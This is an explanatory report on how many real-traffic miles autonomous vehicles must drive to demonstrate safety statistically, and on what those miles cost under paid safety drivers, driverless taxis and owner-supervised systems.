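# Can autonomous vehicles be tested cheaply enough in real traffic to reach the reliability that deployment needs?

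## What would a self-driving car have to show before deployment?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose hardware and software, together called the automated driving system, do all of the driving within stated conditions without human supervision. Before a company puts such cars into general service, it needs some reason to believe that they are safe. The obvious test is to drive them in ordinary traffic and count what goes wrong. This is difficult because human drivers seldom crash relative to the distance they drive. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives the US figures for 2013: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes for every 100 million miles driven. By 2016, Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles in automated mode over six years.

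At human drivers' rates, 1.3 million miles would bring two or three reported crashes, about one reported injury and one-seventieth of a death. Google's cars had 11 crashes over that distance. Two involved an injury, none killed anyone, and seven were too minor to require a report to the motor vehicle authorities. It is hard to conclude much from this record, because a fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would most likely have gone 1.3 million miles without a death too, and Google's cars almost always had a trained operator at the wheel. Kalra and Paddock estimate that proving a car's reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take between hundreds of millions and hundreds of billions of miles.

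The human death rate today is close to what it was then. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, estimates 36,640 deaths for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or one in about 91 million miles. NHTSA's November press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, gives a lower rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, but the rate is usually higher in the second half of the year, so the full-year figure is the better comparison. The rate fell from 1.73 in 1994 before climbing back to 1.38 in 2021, so any claim that a car is safer than human drivers has to specify the year used for comparison.

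### Levels of automation and kinds of mile

Engineers and regulators sort automated cars by the levels defined in SAE International's standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A Level 2 system both steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road and step in whenever necessary. A Level 3 system does all of the driving in certain conditions. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road, but has to take over when the system issues a request. A Level 4 system doesn't need anyone ready to take over. If a component fails, or the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, the system brings the car to a safe state on its own, for instance by pulling over.

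General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, both on sale to the public, are Level 2, and Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. Level 3 cars are very rare. These examples come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body. A higher level does not mean a safer car. SAE International assigns levels by the roles the designers intended for the system and the human, regardless of what either does in practice, so a system designed for Level 4 keeps that level even if it performs poorly.

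For testing, it matters more who, if anyone, was supervising the software. In supervised miles, the software drives while a human watches and must take over when needed. That human may be the owner of a Level 2 car or a safety driver, whom a developer pays to sit in a test vehicle and catch its errors. Driverless miles have no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo calls these rider-only miles and had accumulated 271.3 million by the end of June 2026.

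A crash rate is misleading if it mixes driverless miles with miles when a human driver was aboard. IIHS researchers reviewed US crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and found 89 Waymo crashes of a kind that people would normally report to the police, but only 64 of those happened in driverless operation. They could calculate a rate for Waymo because it voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, but not the miles they drive or whether a human driver was aboard, so the researchers could not calculate rates for the other fleets.

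A rate also applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Every system below Level 5 (a car that could drive anywhere a person can, which does not yet exist) is approved only for certain roads, places, speeds and weather. These are its operating conditions, which the industry calls its "operational design domain". SAE International points out that driverless shuttles on enclosed tracks, such as those at airports, have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep everything unexpected out. A perfect record there would not show how safely a car drives in a city centre on a wet night. In *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety*, a RAND study that Uber's self-driving unit requested, Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues (2018) therefore insist that any comparison between automated fleets, or between a fleet and human drivers, should use data from the same operating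 conditions. Otherwise the result is probably biased. The bias could be large, since the estimated death rate for human driving in 2025 was 0.57 per 100 million miles in Massachusetts and 1.59 in New Mexico.

### What counts as a failure

The failure rate is the number of events of a stated severity per mile driven, and it depends heavily on the severity chosen. "Crash" is too broad a category. Until a change in 2025, the federal reporting rule required operators of automated vehicles to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, whereas human drivers leave about half of all their crashes unreported. IIHS addressed this by counting only "police-reportable" crashes, those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It judged that only 22% of 736 automated-vehicle crashes on public roads met that standard.

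The more serious an event is, the harder it is to dispute that it happened. The table shows how often human drivers have events at each of four severity levels. The first three rates are Waymo's human benchmarks for the cities where it operates, and the last is NHTSA's national figure for 2025.

| Severity level | What counts | Human rate per million miles | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | A crash in which any road user is reported hurt, however slightly | 3.77 | 265,000 |
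| Airbag deployment | A crash in which an airbag goes off in any vehicle involved | 1.61 | 620,000 |
| Serious injury or worse | A crash in which police record an incapacitating injury or a death | 0.21 | 4.8 million |
| Fatal | Each person who dies within 30 days of a crash | 0.011 | 91 million |

The last row is not exactly comparable with the others because it covers all US roads and counts people instead of crashes. In the first row, Waymo's injury benchmark is nearly five times the national rate of 0.77 per million miles that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo's definition leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, counts every vehicle in a crash separately and adds an allowance for unreported crashes. These choices are defensible, but a company that measured its cars by one definition and human drivers by the other could look nearly five times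 better or worse even if the driving were the same.

Testers can measure a fleet's injury rate long before they can measure its death rate, but using the first in place of the second assumes that a system that causes few injuries will also cause few deaths. A system might be very good at avoiding bumps in slow traffic and still have a fault that appears only at high speed.

### Measuring a system and improving it

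Developers test self-driving cars on public roads both to measure how safe the system is and to find faults that engineers can fix. Much of the argument about test miles fails to distinguish between these two purposes.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues similarly distinguish development from demonstration. During development, testers deliberately challenge the system to find its weaknesses, so a day that reveals ten problems is productive. In a demonstration, the developer tries to show outsiders that the finished system meets some level of safety, and finding ten problems would weaken that case.

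California's test miles can help engineers find faults in the software, but they are close to useless for measuring how often the cars would crash with nobody at the wheel. Between September 2014 and November 2018, safety drivers there made 159,840 unplanned takeovers in 3,669,472 miles, or one every 23 miles, according to company reports compiled by Goodall (2021) in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*. Any of those takeovers may point to something the software misread or handled badly. But the drivers were trained to anticipate crashes and were there to prevent them, so the crash count doesn't show how often the cars would have crashed on their own. Adding the takeovers to that count wouldn't correct it, because many of them may have been cautious and unnecessary. Developers can work out afterward what the car would have done if left alone, as Kalra and Paddock describe,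 but that reconstruction has its own errors.

A driverless taxi that carries a passenger along a familiar street for the five-hundredth time without incident adds a mile to the measurement of its failure rate but teaches the engineers almost nothing. To find faults, engineers will send cars to the worst junctions in town, but to measure a failure rate they need the mix of easy and hard driving that customers will ask for.

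### How safe is safe enough?

A measured rate can't show whether a self-driving car is ready for deployment without a standard to compare it with, and people have not agreed on one. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues found that even "safety" had no standard definition for automated vehicles.

The most common proposal is that the car should be at least as safe as the average human driver. Goodall objects that the average includes drivers who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone, so the safety of a car that matched it would statistically fall between that of a drunk driver and a sober one. Society forbids drunk driving, so it would be odd to license a car that drives no better than a mildly impaired person.

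That suggests comparing the car with a careful, sober driver instead. Goodall estimated the difference this makes from a US study that recorded more than 3,500 drivers over three years and 30 million miles. Driving that was sober, rested, attentive and cautious, which Goodall calls model driving, made up about 19% of the driving sampled but 12% of the crashes. From this Goodall derives a rate of 13.5 crashes per million miles, a third lower than the 20.2 for all driving. Nearly all of the gain came from attention. Attentive driving alone had a rate of 13.5, while sober driving alone had a rate of 20.1.

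The one-third figure probably understates the gap for deaths. The study counted low-speed knocks that did no damage, which vastly outnumber fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite federal statistics showing that 41% of fatal crashes involve drunkenness. Drunkenness may not have caused all of them, but a sober driver's death rate is probably further below average than their rate of minor knocks.

Others want the car to be several times safer than people, and Goodall found proposals ranging from twice to a hundred times as safe. The public also tends to want more safety from automated cars than from human drivers. In a survey of 499 residents of Tianjin, China, half would accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles from human drivers but only 0.028 from automated cars. Goodall notes that the surveyors had quoted US crash rates that were about a quarter of the true ones, which may have lowered the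 answers. In an online survey of 504 people, two-thirds wanted an automated car to be safer than they were, and 81% thought they were better than the median driver.

Such demands have a limit as long as people share the road, because human drivers would still hit a car that never made a mistake. If the standard counts every crash regardless of fault, as Waymo's comparisons do, a hundredfold improvement may be impossible for any software.

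US law sets a different, non-numerical standard. NHTSA must order manufacturers to remedy defects that pose an "unreasonable risk" of crashes, death or injury, and a vehicle may be defective even if it complies with every performance rule. A fleet could therefore be safer overall than the average driver and still fail this standard because it repeatedly makes one avoidable error, for example at railway crossings.

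The number of test miles needed depends on the safety standard. At the 2025 death rate, a fleet exactly as safe as average would have one death per 91 million miles. A fleet a third safer would have one per 136 million miles, and a fleet ten times safer would have one per 900 million or more, so a stricter target means waiting longer to see even one death. The miles needed also depend on how far the car's death rate is below the standard, because a smaller difference takes more miles to establish. If a car halves the human death rate, its rate is 50% below the average driver's but only 25% below that of a careful driver whose own rate is a third below average. If the standard is five times safer than average, the same car falls short, and no amount of driving will show otherwise. Kalra and Paddock also mention a more lenient test, which requires showing only that the car is no more than slightly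 worse than human drivers. A car that is in fact better than they are needs fewer miles to pass this test.

### What "cheaply" can mean

Money is the plainest cost. Each supervised mile takes a vehicle, its sensors and somebody's wages.

Testing also takes time, which more money can only partly reduce. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving around the clock, every day of the year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. The fleet would cover 22 million miles a year, and at the average human fatality rate it would take about four years to reach one expected death. If the cars are in fact safer than human drivers, deploying them earlier would prevent some of the deaths in a year like 2025, which had 36,640. Kalra and Paddock consider approving cars that only appear safer a more dangerous mistake than delaying cars that really are.

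Testing in real traffic also puts people at risk who, unlike robotaxi passengers and safety drivers, never agreed to take part, such as a cyclist in the next lane. Simulation and closed test tracks are appealing partly because they spare the public this risk. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues advise regulators to focus during development on the danger to the public and leave the pace of progress to the developer.

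Reducing the time, money or risk involved in testing often increases one of the others. A larger fleet covers the miles sooner but costs more to run. Removing the safety driver saves a wage and is the only way to measure directly how the car performs alone, but it removes the person who catches the car's mistakes.

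## How many miles does it take to prove a failure rate?

A clean record can come from safe driving or from luck. A test has to cover enough miles to make luck an unlikely explanation, and the distance depends on the failure rate the tester wants to rule out. Kalra and Paddock begin with the most favourable case, a fleet that never kills anyone.

Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile, and R = 1 − F the chance of completing that mile without one. If every mile carries the same risk and no mile affects the next, the chance of completing n miles without a failure is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Take a car exactly as deadly as human drivers were in 2013, with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It has a 90% chance of driving 10 million miles without killing anyone, so a clean record of that length shows almost nothing. Its chance of a clean 100 million miles is 34%. Once the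 distance is so long that the chance falls to 5%, a tester who sees a clean record can reject the human death rate with 95% confidence. In general, a clean record of n miles supports a confidence level C of

C = 1 − Rⁿ

and solving for the distance gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

When F is very small, ln(R) almost equals −F. At 95% confidence, ln(1 − C) is ln(0.05), or −3.00, so the distance is about 3 divided by the failure rate. For the human death rate, this is 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's round-the-clock fleet of 100 cars would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

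The 95% describes how the test performs over many uses. If twenty developers each tested a car exactly as deadly as the average driver, about one would pass. A pass therefore doesn't mean that the car has a 95% chance of being safer than the average driver. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that a pass also doesn't show how good the car is.

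Testers can shorten the distance by accepting less confidence. At 50%, which Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components, they would need 64 million failure-free miles, compared with 422 million at 99%. ISO 21448, an international standard that covers hazards from driving systems misjudging their surroundings, contains the same formula but requires no particular confidence level. Its worked example uses 67%, which would mean about 102 million miles here. Betschinske and colleagues regard lowering the confidence without a good argument as a major threat to the test's validity, because it lets more bad systems pass.

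### When someone dies during the test

Even a very safe car may kill someone in 275 million miles. To allow for that, the tester needs the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count of rare, independent events. If m is the number of deaths that human drivers would cause on average over the test distance, the chance that an equally deadly car causes k or fewer is

P(k or fewer) = e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᵏ/k!)

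The tester sets this equal to 5% and solves for m. With k = 0, only the first term remains, so e⁻ᵐ = 0.05 and m is 3.00, as before. With k = 1, the equation is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m) = 0.05, and m is 4.74. Dividing each m by the human death rate gives the distance.

| Deaths in the test | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
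| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

Allowing one death adds 160 million miles to the required distance, allowing a second adds another 142 million, and allowing a third adds another 134 million. The tester has to choose how many deaths to allow before starting. In the version Betschinske and colleagues describe, any failure ends a zero-failure test, and the developer starts again from zero miles, after changing the system if the failure was serious enough.

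The top row is a risky choice for the developer, even though it looks cheapest. A car that halves the human death rate would cause 1.5 deaths on average in 275 million miles, so it has only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. A car that is 80% safer than human drivers has a 55% chance.

### Estimating a rate and showing an improvement

The clean-record test only puts an upper limit on the death rate. Kalra and Paddock also ask how far a fleet must drive to estimate the rate itself. A count of x rare events typically varies by about √x through chance, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96√x on either side, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. For the estimate to be within 20%, that share must equal 0.2, which makes x about 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The percentage error shrinks with the square root of the count, so halving it to 10% takes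 four times the distance, or 35 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock's last calculation is the closest to the policy question. They assume that a car is 20% safer than human drivers and calculate how far it must drive to show that it is safer at all. The 95% confidence level limits the risk of passing a car that is no safer than human drivers. The test could also fail a car that is safer, so they require 80% statistical power, which means the test must be large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

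Call the human rate h and the car's rate a. Over n miles, the car causes (h − a)n fewer deaths than human drivers on average, while chance moves its own count up or down by about √(an). The gap must be 1.645 times that variation for 95% confidence, plus another 0.842 times for 80% power. Setting (h − a)n equal to 2.487√(an) and solving gives

n = a × (2.487 / (h − a))²

With h at 1.09 and a at 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 11.3 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 124 deaths over that distance, and the car about 99. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces the distance to 5 billion miles, but the power is only 50%, so a car with a true rate of 0.872 would fail the test half the time.

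Kalra and Paddock apply all three calculations to deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes. The times in brackets are for the same 100 cars.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events (95% confidence) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
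| Its rate to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| That it beats human drivers, if it is really 20% better (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

In each row, the distance is inversely proportional to the frequency of the event. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so each distance for injuries is about one-seventieth of the distance for deaths.

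### The size of the improvement

The 11 billion miles is the best-known of these results, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the car is only 20% safer. If A is the improvement as a fraction, the formula becomes

n = 6.19 × (1 − A) / (A² × h)

and the A² has a huge effect. For a 5% improvement, Kalra and Paddock get 215 billion miles, which would take their fleet nearly 10,000 years. For a 50% improvement the formula gives 1.1 billion miles, and for 80% only 177 million.

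The last figure, 177 million miles, must be too low. At the human death rate, that distance would bring 1.9 deaths on average, and a car no safer than human drivers would have a 14% chance of causing none. That is well above the 5% significance threshold, so even a record with no deaths would not be statistically significant. The formula fails here because it approximates the number of deaths with a bell curve, which Kalra and Paddock describe as suitable when the expected count is above 30. A car 80% safer than human drivers would cause an average of 0.39 deaths over that distance.

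For an exact test, we use the multipliers from the Poisson table and calculate how often the safer car would pass. If the test allows no deaths, the car passes 55% of the time at 275 million miles. Allowing one death raises this to 75% at 435 million miles, and allowing two raises it to 87% at 578 million. The power jumps from 75% to 87% because the number of deaths allowed must be a whole number, so the shortest test that reaches the target of 80% power is about 580 million miles.

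| True improvement over human drivers | Kalra and Paddock's formula | Exact Poisson test | Most deaths the car can cause and still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 billion miles | 13 billion | About 120 |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 12 |
| 80% | 177 million | 578 million | 2 |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million | 1 |

The exact figures are all higher, though the difference hardly matters at 20%. At the other end, they cannot fall below 275 million miles, because even a car that never killed anyone would have to drive that far.

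Kalra and Paddock concluded that a fleet of 100 cars could not practically demonstrate any improvement in the death rate between 5% and 90%. The exact test supports this conclusion, since such a fleet would take 26 years to drive 578 million miles. A fleet of 5,000 cars on the same schedule would drive that distance in a little over six months, but it would need about 12 years if the cars were only 20% safer.

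A modest test programme could cover enough miles to demonstrate a large improvement in injuries. Dividing the same multiplier of 6.30 by the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles gives 8.2 million miles for a car that is 80% better. A fleet that had only two injuries in 10 million miles would have shown a lower injury rate than human drivers at 95% confidence. When the RAND report came out, Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles of driving would not allow "statistical conclusions about safety and reliability". That is true of deaths and of small improvements in injuries, but not of an improvement in injuries this large.

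Waymo explains that when one group has driven far more than the other, statistical significance depends on the number of events in the smaller group and the size of the difference. Its own cars had 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, a rate 71% below the human benchmark. Waymo recalculated the uncertainty as if the benchmark rested on fewer and fewer human miles. The result stayed significant with only 10 million human miles, and miles beyond 100 million made almost no difference.

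Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known and warned that allowing for uncertainty in it would require even more miles. Random variation in the human figures turns out to matter very little, which partly answers their concern. But unreported crashes and differences between the roads that humans and autonomous vehicles drive on also cause errors, and more data on human driving would not remove them.

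Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test deaths separately. Its 271.3 million driverless miles are roughly the minimum needed to show that a fleet with no deaths has a death rate below the 2025 national rate.

### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Within days of the RAND report's publication, Bishop (2016) raised a simpler objection in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, posted to a mailing list for system safety specialists. Bishop, chief scientist at the safety consultancy Adelard, proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from killing anyone, and driverless cars will have them too. Bishop read from RAND's graph that about a million miles would show with 95% confidence that a driverless car crashes no more often than a human-driven one. A hundred cars could cover that distance in a year by driving 10,000 miles each.

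The arithmetic is about right. Kalra and Paddock's figure is 1.6 million miles for reported crashes, and it falls to about 0.8 million if the human rate includes their estimate of unreported ones. But the cars must drive these distances without a single crash. In 1.3 million miles, Google's test cars had already had four crashes serious enough to report, so they would have failed. A car with 20% fewer reported crashes than human drivers would have only a 9% chance of completing 1.6 million miles without one, and a fair test of such a car takes the 65 million miles in RAND's table. Bishop's proposal keeps the test short only if the car is much safer than human drivers. With an 80% improvement, the exact test needs 3.3 million miles.

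Crash counts, like injury counts, can stand in for death counts only if the two fall in proportion. Human drivers had roughly 174 reported crashes for every death in 2013, and driverless cars might have a different ratio. Thomas (2016) added another condition, that the test cars must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human-driven fleet.

### More lenient tests and early looks

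Kalra and Paddock's more lenient standard, which allows a car to be slightly worse than human drivers, calls for a non-inferiority test. They do not calculate how many fewer miles it would require. If the permitted margin is 10%, the test has to distinguish the car's failure rate from 1.1 times the human rate. For a car that is really 20% safer than human drivers, the gap to be detected grows from 20% of the human rate to 30%, which by RAND's formula reduces the distance from 11.3 billion miles to 5 billion. A car exactly as safe as human drivers could never be shown to be safer, but it could pass this test after about 57 billion miles.

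The margin shortens the test only slightly for a much safer car. At an 80% improvement, the exact test requires 525 million miles instead of 578 million. The margin also allows a small chance of approving a car that really is 10% worse. If such cars did all the driving in the United States, they would cause about 3,700 more deaths a year, based on the 2025 level.

A developer who tries to save miles by starting with a short test and extending it after each death raises the chance that a bad car will pass. For example, the developer might plan to drive 275 million miles with no deaths, then extend the test to 435 million after one death, 578 million after a second and 711 million after a third. Each distance is correct for a test planned from the start to allow that number of deaths, but using them one after another gives the car four chances to pass. A car exactly as deadly as the average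 driver would pass at one of the four points about 11% of the time, more than double the intended 5%. If the developer could keep extending the test indefinitely, the car would eventually pass. Betschinske and colleagues therefore say that testers may not extend a standard test after seeing the result.

The sequential probability ratio test, devised by Abraham Wald, is one statistical method that allows continuous checking. The tester chooses two possible failure rates and tracks how many times more likely the record is under one than the other. For example, the rates could be the human death rate and a rate 80% lower, with a 5% risk of passing a car at the human rate and a 20% risk of failing one at the lower rate. The car then passes once its record is 16 times more likely under the lower rate. Miles without a death raise this ratio, and each death divides it by five. The car passes after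 318 million miles with no deaths, 502 million with one, or 687 million with two. Continuous checking therefore requires 15% to 19% more miles than the fixed tests do for the same number of deaths.

Betschinske and colleagues see this freedom as the method's main advantage, because a developer doesn't have to restart the test from zero after a failure. They also criticise a published version for driver-assistance systems. It requires shorter test distances because it compares a barely acceptable system with a worse one, but it no longer guarantees that an unacceptable system will usually fail.

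### Independent miles at a constant rate

All these results assume that the expected number of failures grows in proportion to distance and that one failure doesn't make another more or less likely, but neither assumption is quite true of cars.

A single crash can kill several people, so deaths are not independent, and fatal crashes are rarer than deaths. A car at the human death rate therefore has a slightly better chance of a clean record than the formula implies, which makes 275 million miles a little too low. Cars in a fleet also share software, so a fault that appears only when traffic lights lose power could affect dozens of them on the same evening. Clustered failures like these increase the number of miles needed.

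The assumption of a constant rate can hold even if some miles are more dangerous than others, as long as the test has the same mix of easy and hard miles as the service. If half of a car's fatal risk comes from the 2% of miles it will drive at night in heavy rain, a test fleet that stays in its depot on such nights will measure about half the true death rate. Driving ten times as far in good weather will make that estimate more precise but will not correct the error.

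The failure rate must also stay constant over time. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls the RAND calculation dated and lists threats to any conclusion drawn from it. The first is that each software update may invalidate the miles driven before it.

Software can have a failure rate even though a program doesn't wear out and does the same thing every time in exactly the same situation. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper on aircraft computers. The program gives a right or wrong answer to each input, but the outside world supplies the inputs unpredictably, so wrong answers appear at random. On this view, a self-driving car's failure rate depends on both its software and the roads it drives on.

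### The older argument about aircraft software

Engineers applied standard reliability statistics to aircraft software more than twenty years before RAND applied them to cars. Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its average time between failures would be 10 billion hours, so the first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear if only one copy were tested. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and they thought developers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

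Even if developers find and fix faults during the test, it would still take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli took data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to below 0.001 as its developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. As a program improves, each remaining fault causes failures less often, so it takes longer to find and removing it helps less.

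Littlewood and Strigini (1993) independently reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. In their data from testing a command and control system, the average time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the total time spent testing rose nearly twelvefold. They add that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the program for a long time afterwards.

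They also offer a simple rule for an observer who knows nothing else about the system. After a period without failure, the system has a 50% chance of running equally long again without one. A fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death would have a 50% chance of driving the next 275 million without one. Before expecting a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours, unless there were strong reasons for confidence before the test began.

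Cars look almost easy to test next to aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, human drivers cause one death in about 3.7 million hours. The usual requirement for critical systems on civil airliners, less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, is about 270 times stricter. Cars are also cheap enough to test in large numbers. If 10,000 cars had the human death rate and drove around the clock, as in RAND's schedule, their first death would come after 15 days on average, compared with Butler and Finelli's 114 years for 10,000 flight computers. Looking back in a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that other writers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove, which they never set. They had meant to show how much failure-free operation a claim requires, so that readers could judge whether they could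 afford it.

The RAND paper's fleet size was still disputed in December 2025, when the paper came up again on the safety engineers' mailing list. Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called the 400-year figure "just silly" because it was based on only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the same 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

Strigini (2025) replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a vehicle is safe enough to begin mass operation, for which a small test fleet is the realistic assumption. A fleet of 100,000 can show whether a car already in mass use has been safe. Strigini compared this with aviation, where accident statistics show in retrospect that most large airliners have been safe, but a regulator certifying a new type has to judge whether it will be among the few that kill many passengers before the manufacturer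 fixes the design.

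## What do test miles cost, and can customers drive them?

A developer who needs 275 million or 11 billion miles can pay safety drivers to sit in test cars, run driverless taxis whose fares cover some of the cost, or sell the software to car owners who supervise it. Owner supervision is by far the cheapest option, but it provides little evidence of how a car would drive unsupervised.

### Paid safety drivers

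Developers rarely publish what a supervised test mile costs, so any estimate depends on assumptions. Suppose a safety driver costs $40 an hour, including taxes and benefits, and the car averages 25 miles per hour, the speed Kalra and Paddock assumed for their hypothetical fleet. The driver then adds $1.60 to each mile. Waymo built its current fleet on the Jaguar I-PACE, which costs $150,000 to $200,000 fully equipped, according to FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026), whose author worked at Waymo in 2019 and 2020. Spreading $175,000 over an assumed life of 250,000 miles adds $0.70 a mile. Electricity, repairs, insurance, depots and data storage might add another $0.70. The total is $3 a mile, excluding the cost of software engineers.

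At this price, 275 million miles cost $825 million and 11 billion miles cost $33 billion. A second person in each car would raise those totals to about $1.3 billion and $51 billion. Driving 275 million miles takes 11 million hours, or a year's work for 5,500 full-time drivers. Driving 11 billion miles would be a year's work for 220,000.

A rich company could afford the shorter test. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (*Waymo自動駕駛營收成長虧損擴大 Alphabet仍重金投資AI*, 2026). The longer test would cost more than that $21 billion total.

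### Driverless taxis

Removing the safety driver cuts the assumed cost from $3 a mile to $1.40 and lets the company sell the ride. The investment bank Morgan Stanley, which FutureSearch cites, also puts Waymo's cost at roughly $1.40 a mile, though the exact match is a coincidence. Driverless cars still need remote workers to help them. One worker paid $40 an hour to look after 20 cars would add only eight cents a mile.

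Waymo gives about 500,000 paid rides a week, which would take roughly 3,600 cars at 20 trips per car per day. The blog Live in the Future estimates an average fare of $13.65, while FutureSearch's figure of about $130 million in ride revenue per quarter implies $20. If a car covers eight miles for each ride, including the empty miles between passengers, fares bring in $1.71 to $2.50 a mile. On these assumptions, fares more than cover the cost of an extra mile, so the company collects its safety data at no net cost.

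Waymo's accounts look much worse than that. Its parent company, Alphabet, reports Waymo's results within a division called Other Bets, which lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. That is a loss of $5.50 for every dollar of revenue, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. At eight miles a ride, Waymo drives about 52 million miles a quarter, so if the whole loss were Waymo's, it would be losing $39 a mile, or nearly $11 billion over 275 million miles. But the division includes other businesses, such as drone delivery, and much of the loss presumably pays for engineers, computing and new cities. Those costs don't rise with each mile, so the $39 can't be scaled up to 11 billion miles. A company still has to bear them before it can sell rides.

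Cheaper cars should help. Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, starts from a Chinese-built base car costing about $32,000. FutureSearch calculates that the Ojai could pay for itself in three or four months. That estimate is too optimistic, because the $32,000 leaves out Waymo's sensors and computers, and import duties add around 127%.

A taxi service also can't provide the first miles. In London, Waymo is testing about 100 Jaguars with a specialist in every car, and in US cities it has launched its service 9 to 18 months after it began driving with no one in the driver's seat. Once a service is running, it can practically cover the shorter distance. Alphabet's chief executive said in October that Waymo had passed 300 million fully autonomous miles, according to 金融界's *谷歌 Q3 亏损 20 亿美元，GOOGL 恐现六年最大跌幅* (2026). At 52 million miles a quarter, 11 billion miles would still take 53 years.

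### Owners who pay to supervise

Tesla's customers could drive 11 billion miles in about a year. The company's Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, uses eight cameras to steer, brake and navigate on most roads while the owner watches. It had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, according to 苏's *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (2026). In May, the fleet passed 10.03 billion supervised miles, including 3.7 billion in cities, and was adding about 29 million a day, according to Carscoops. By November, Tesla's total for assisted driving had reached 27.5 billion kilometres (17 billion miles), according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026).

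Tesla owners driving 29 million miles a day cover 275 million miles in less than ten days. They provide the cars, electricity and supervision, and they also pay for the software. If every subscriber pays $99 a month, the price Tesla's finance chief quoted in 2025, the company collects about $2.1 billion a year, or 20 cents a mile.

| Who supervises | Cost to the developer per mile | 275 million miles | 11 billion miles | Whose driving the crash record reflects |
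|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paid safety driver | $3.00 | $825 million | $33 billion | The software and a trained supervisor |
| Nobody in the car (taxi service, before fares) | $1.40 | $385 million | $15 billion | The software, with some remote help |
| The car's owner | None; the owner pays about $0.20 | $55 million in income | $2.2 billion in income | The software and an ordinary driver |

The last row excludes the cost of using the data the cars record. Tesla had about 300 people in Utah labelling video before its Austin taxi launch in 2025, according to Reuters (2026), which interviewed nine former labellers and a former Tesla engineer. The interviewees described months of filming and labelling the streets of one small zone, although Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had promised a general system that needed no local preparation.

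### Musk's six and ten billion miles

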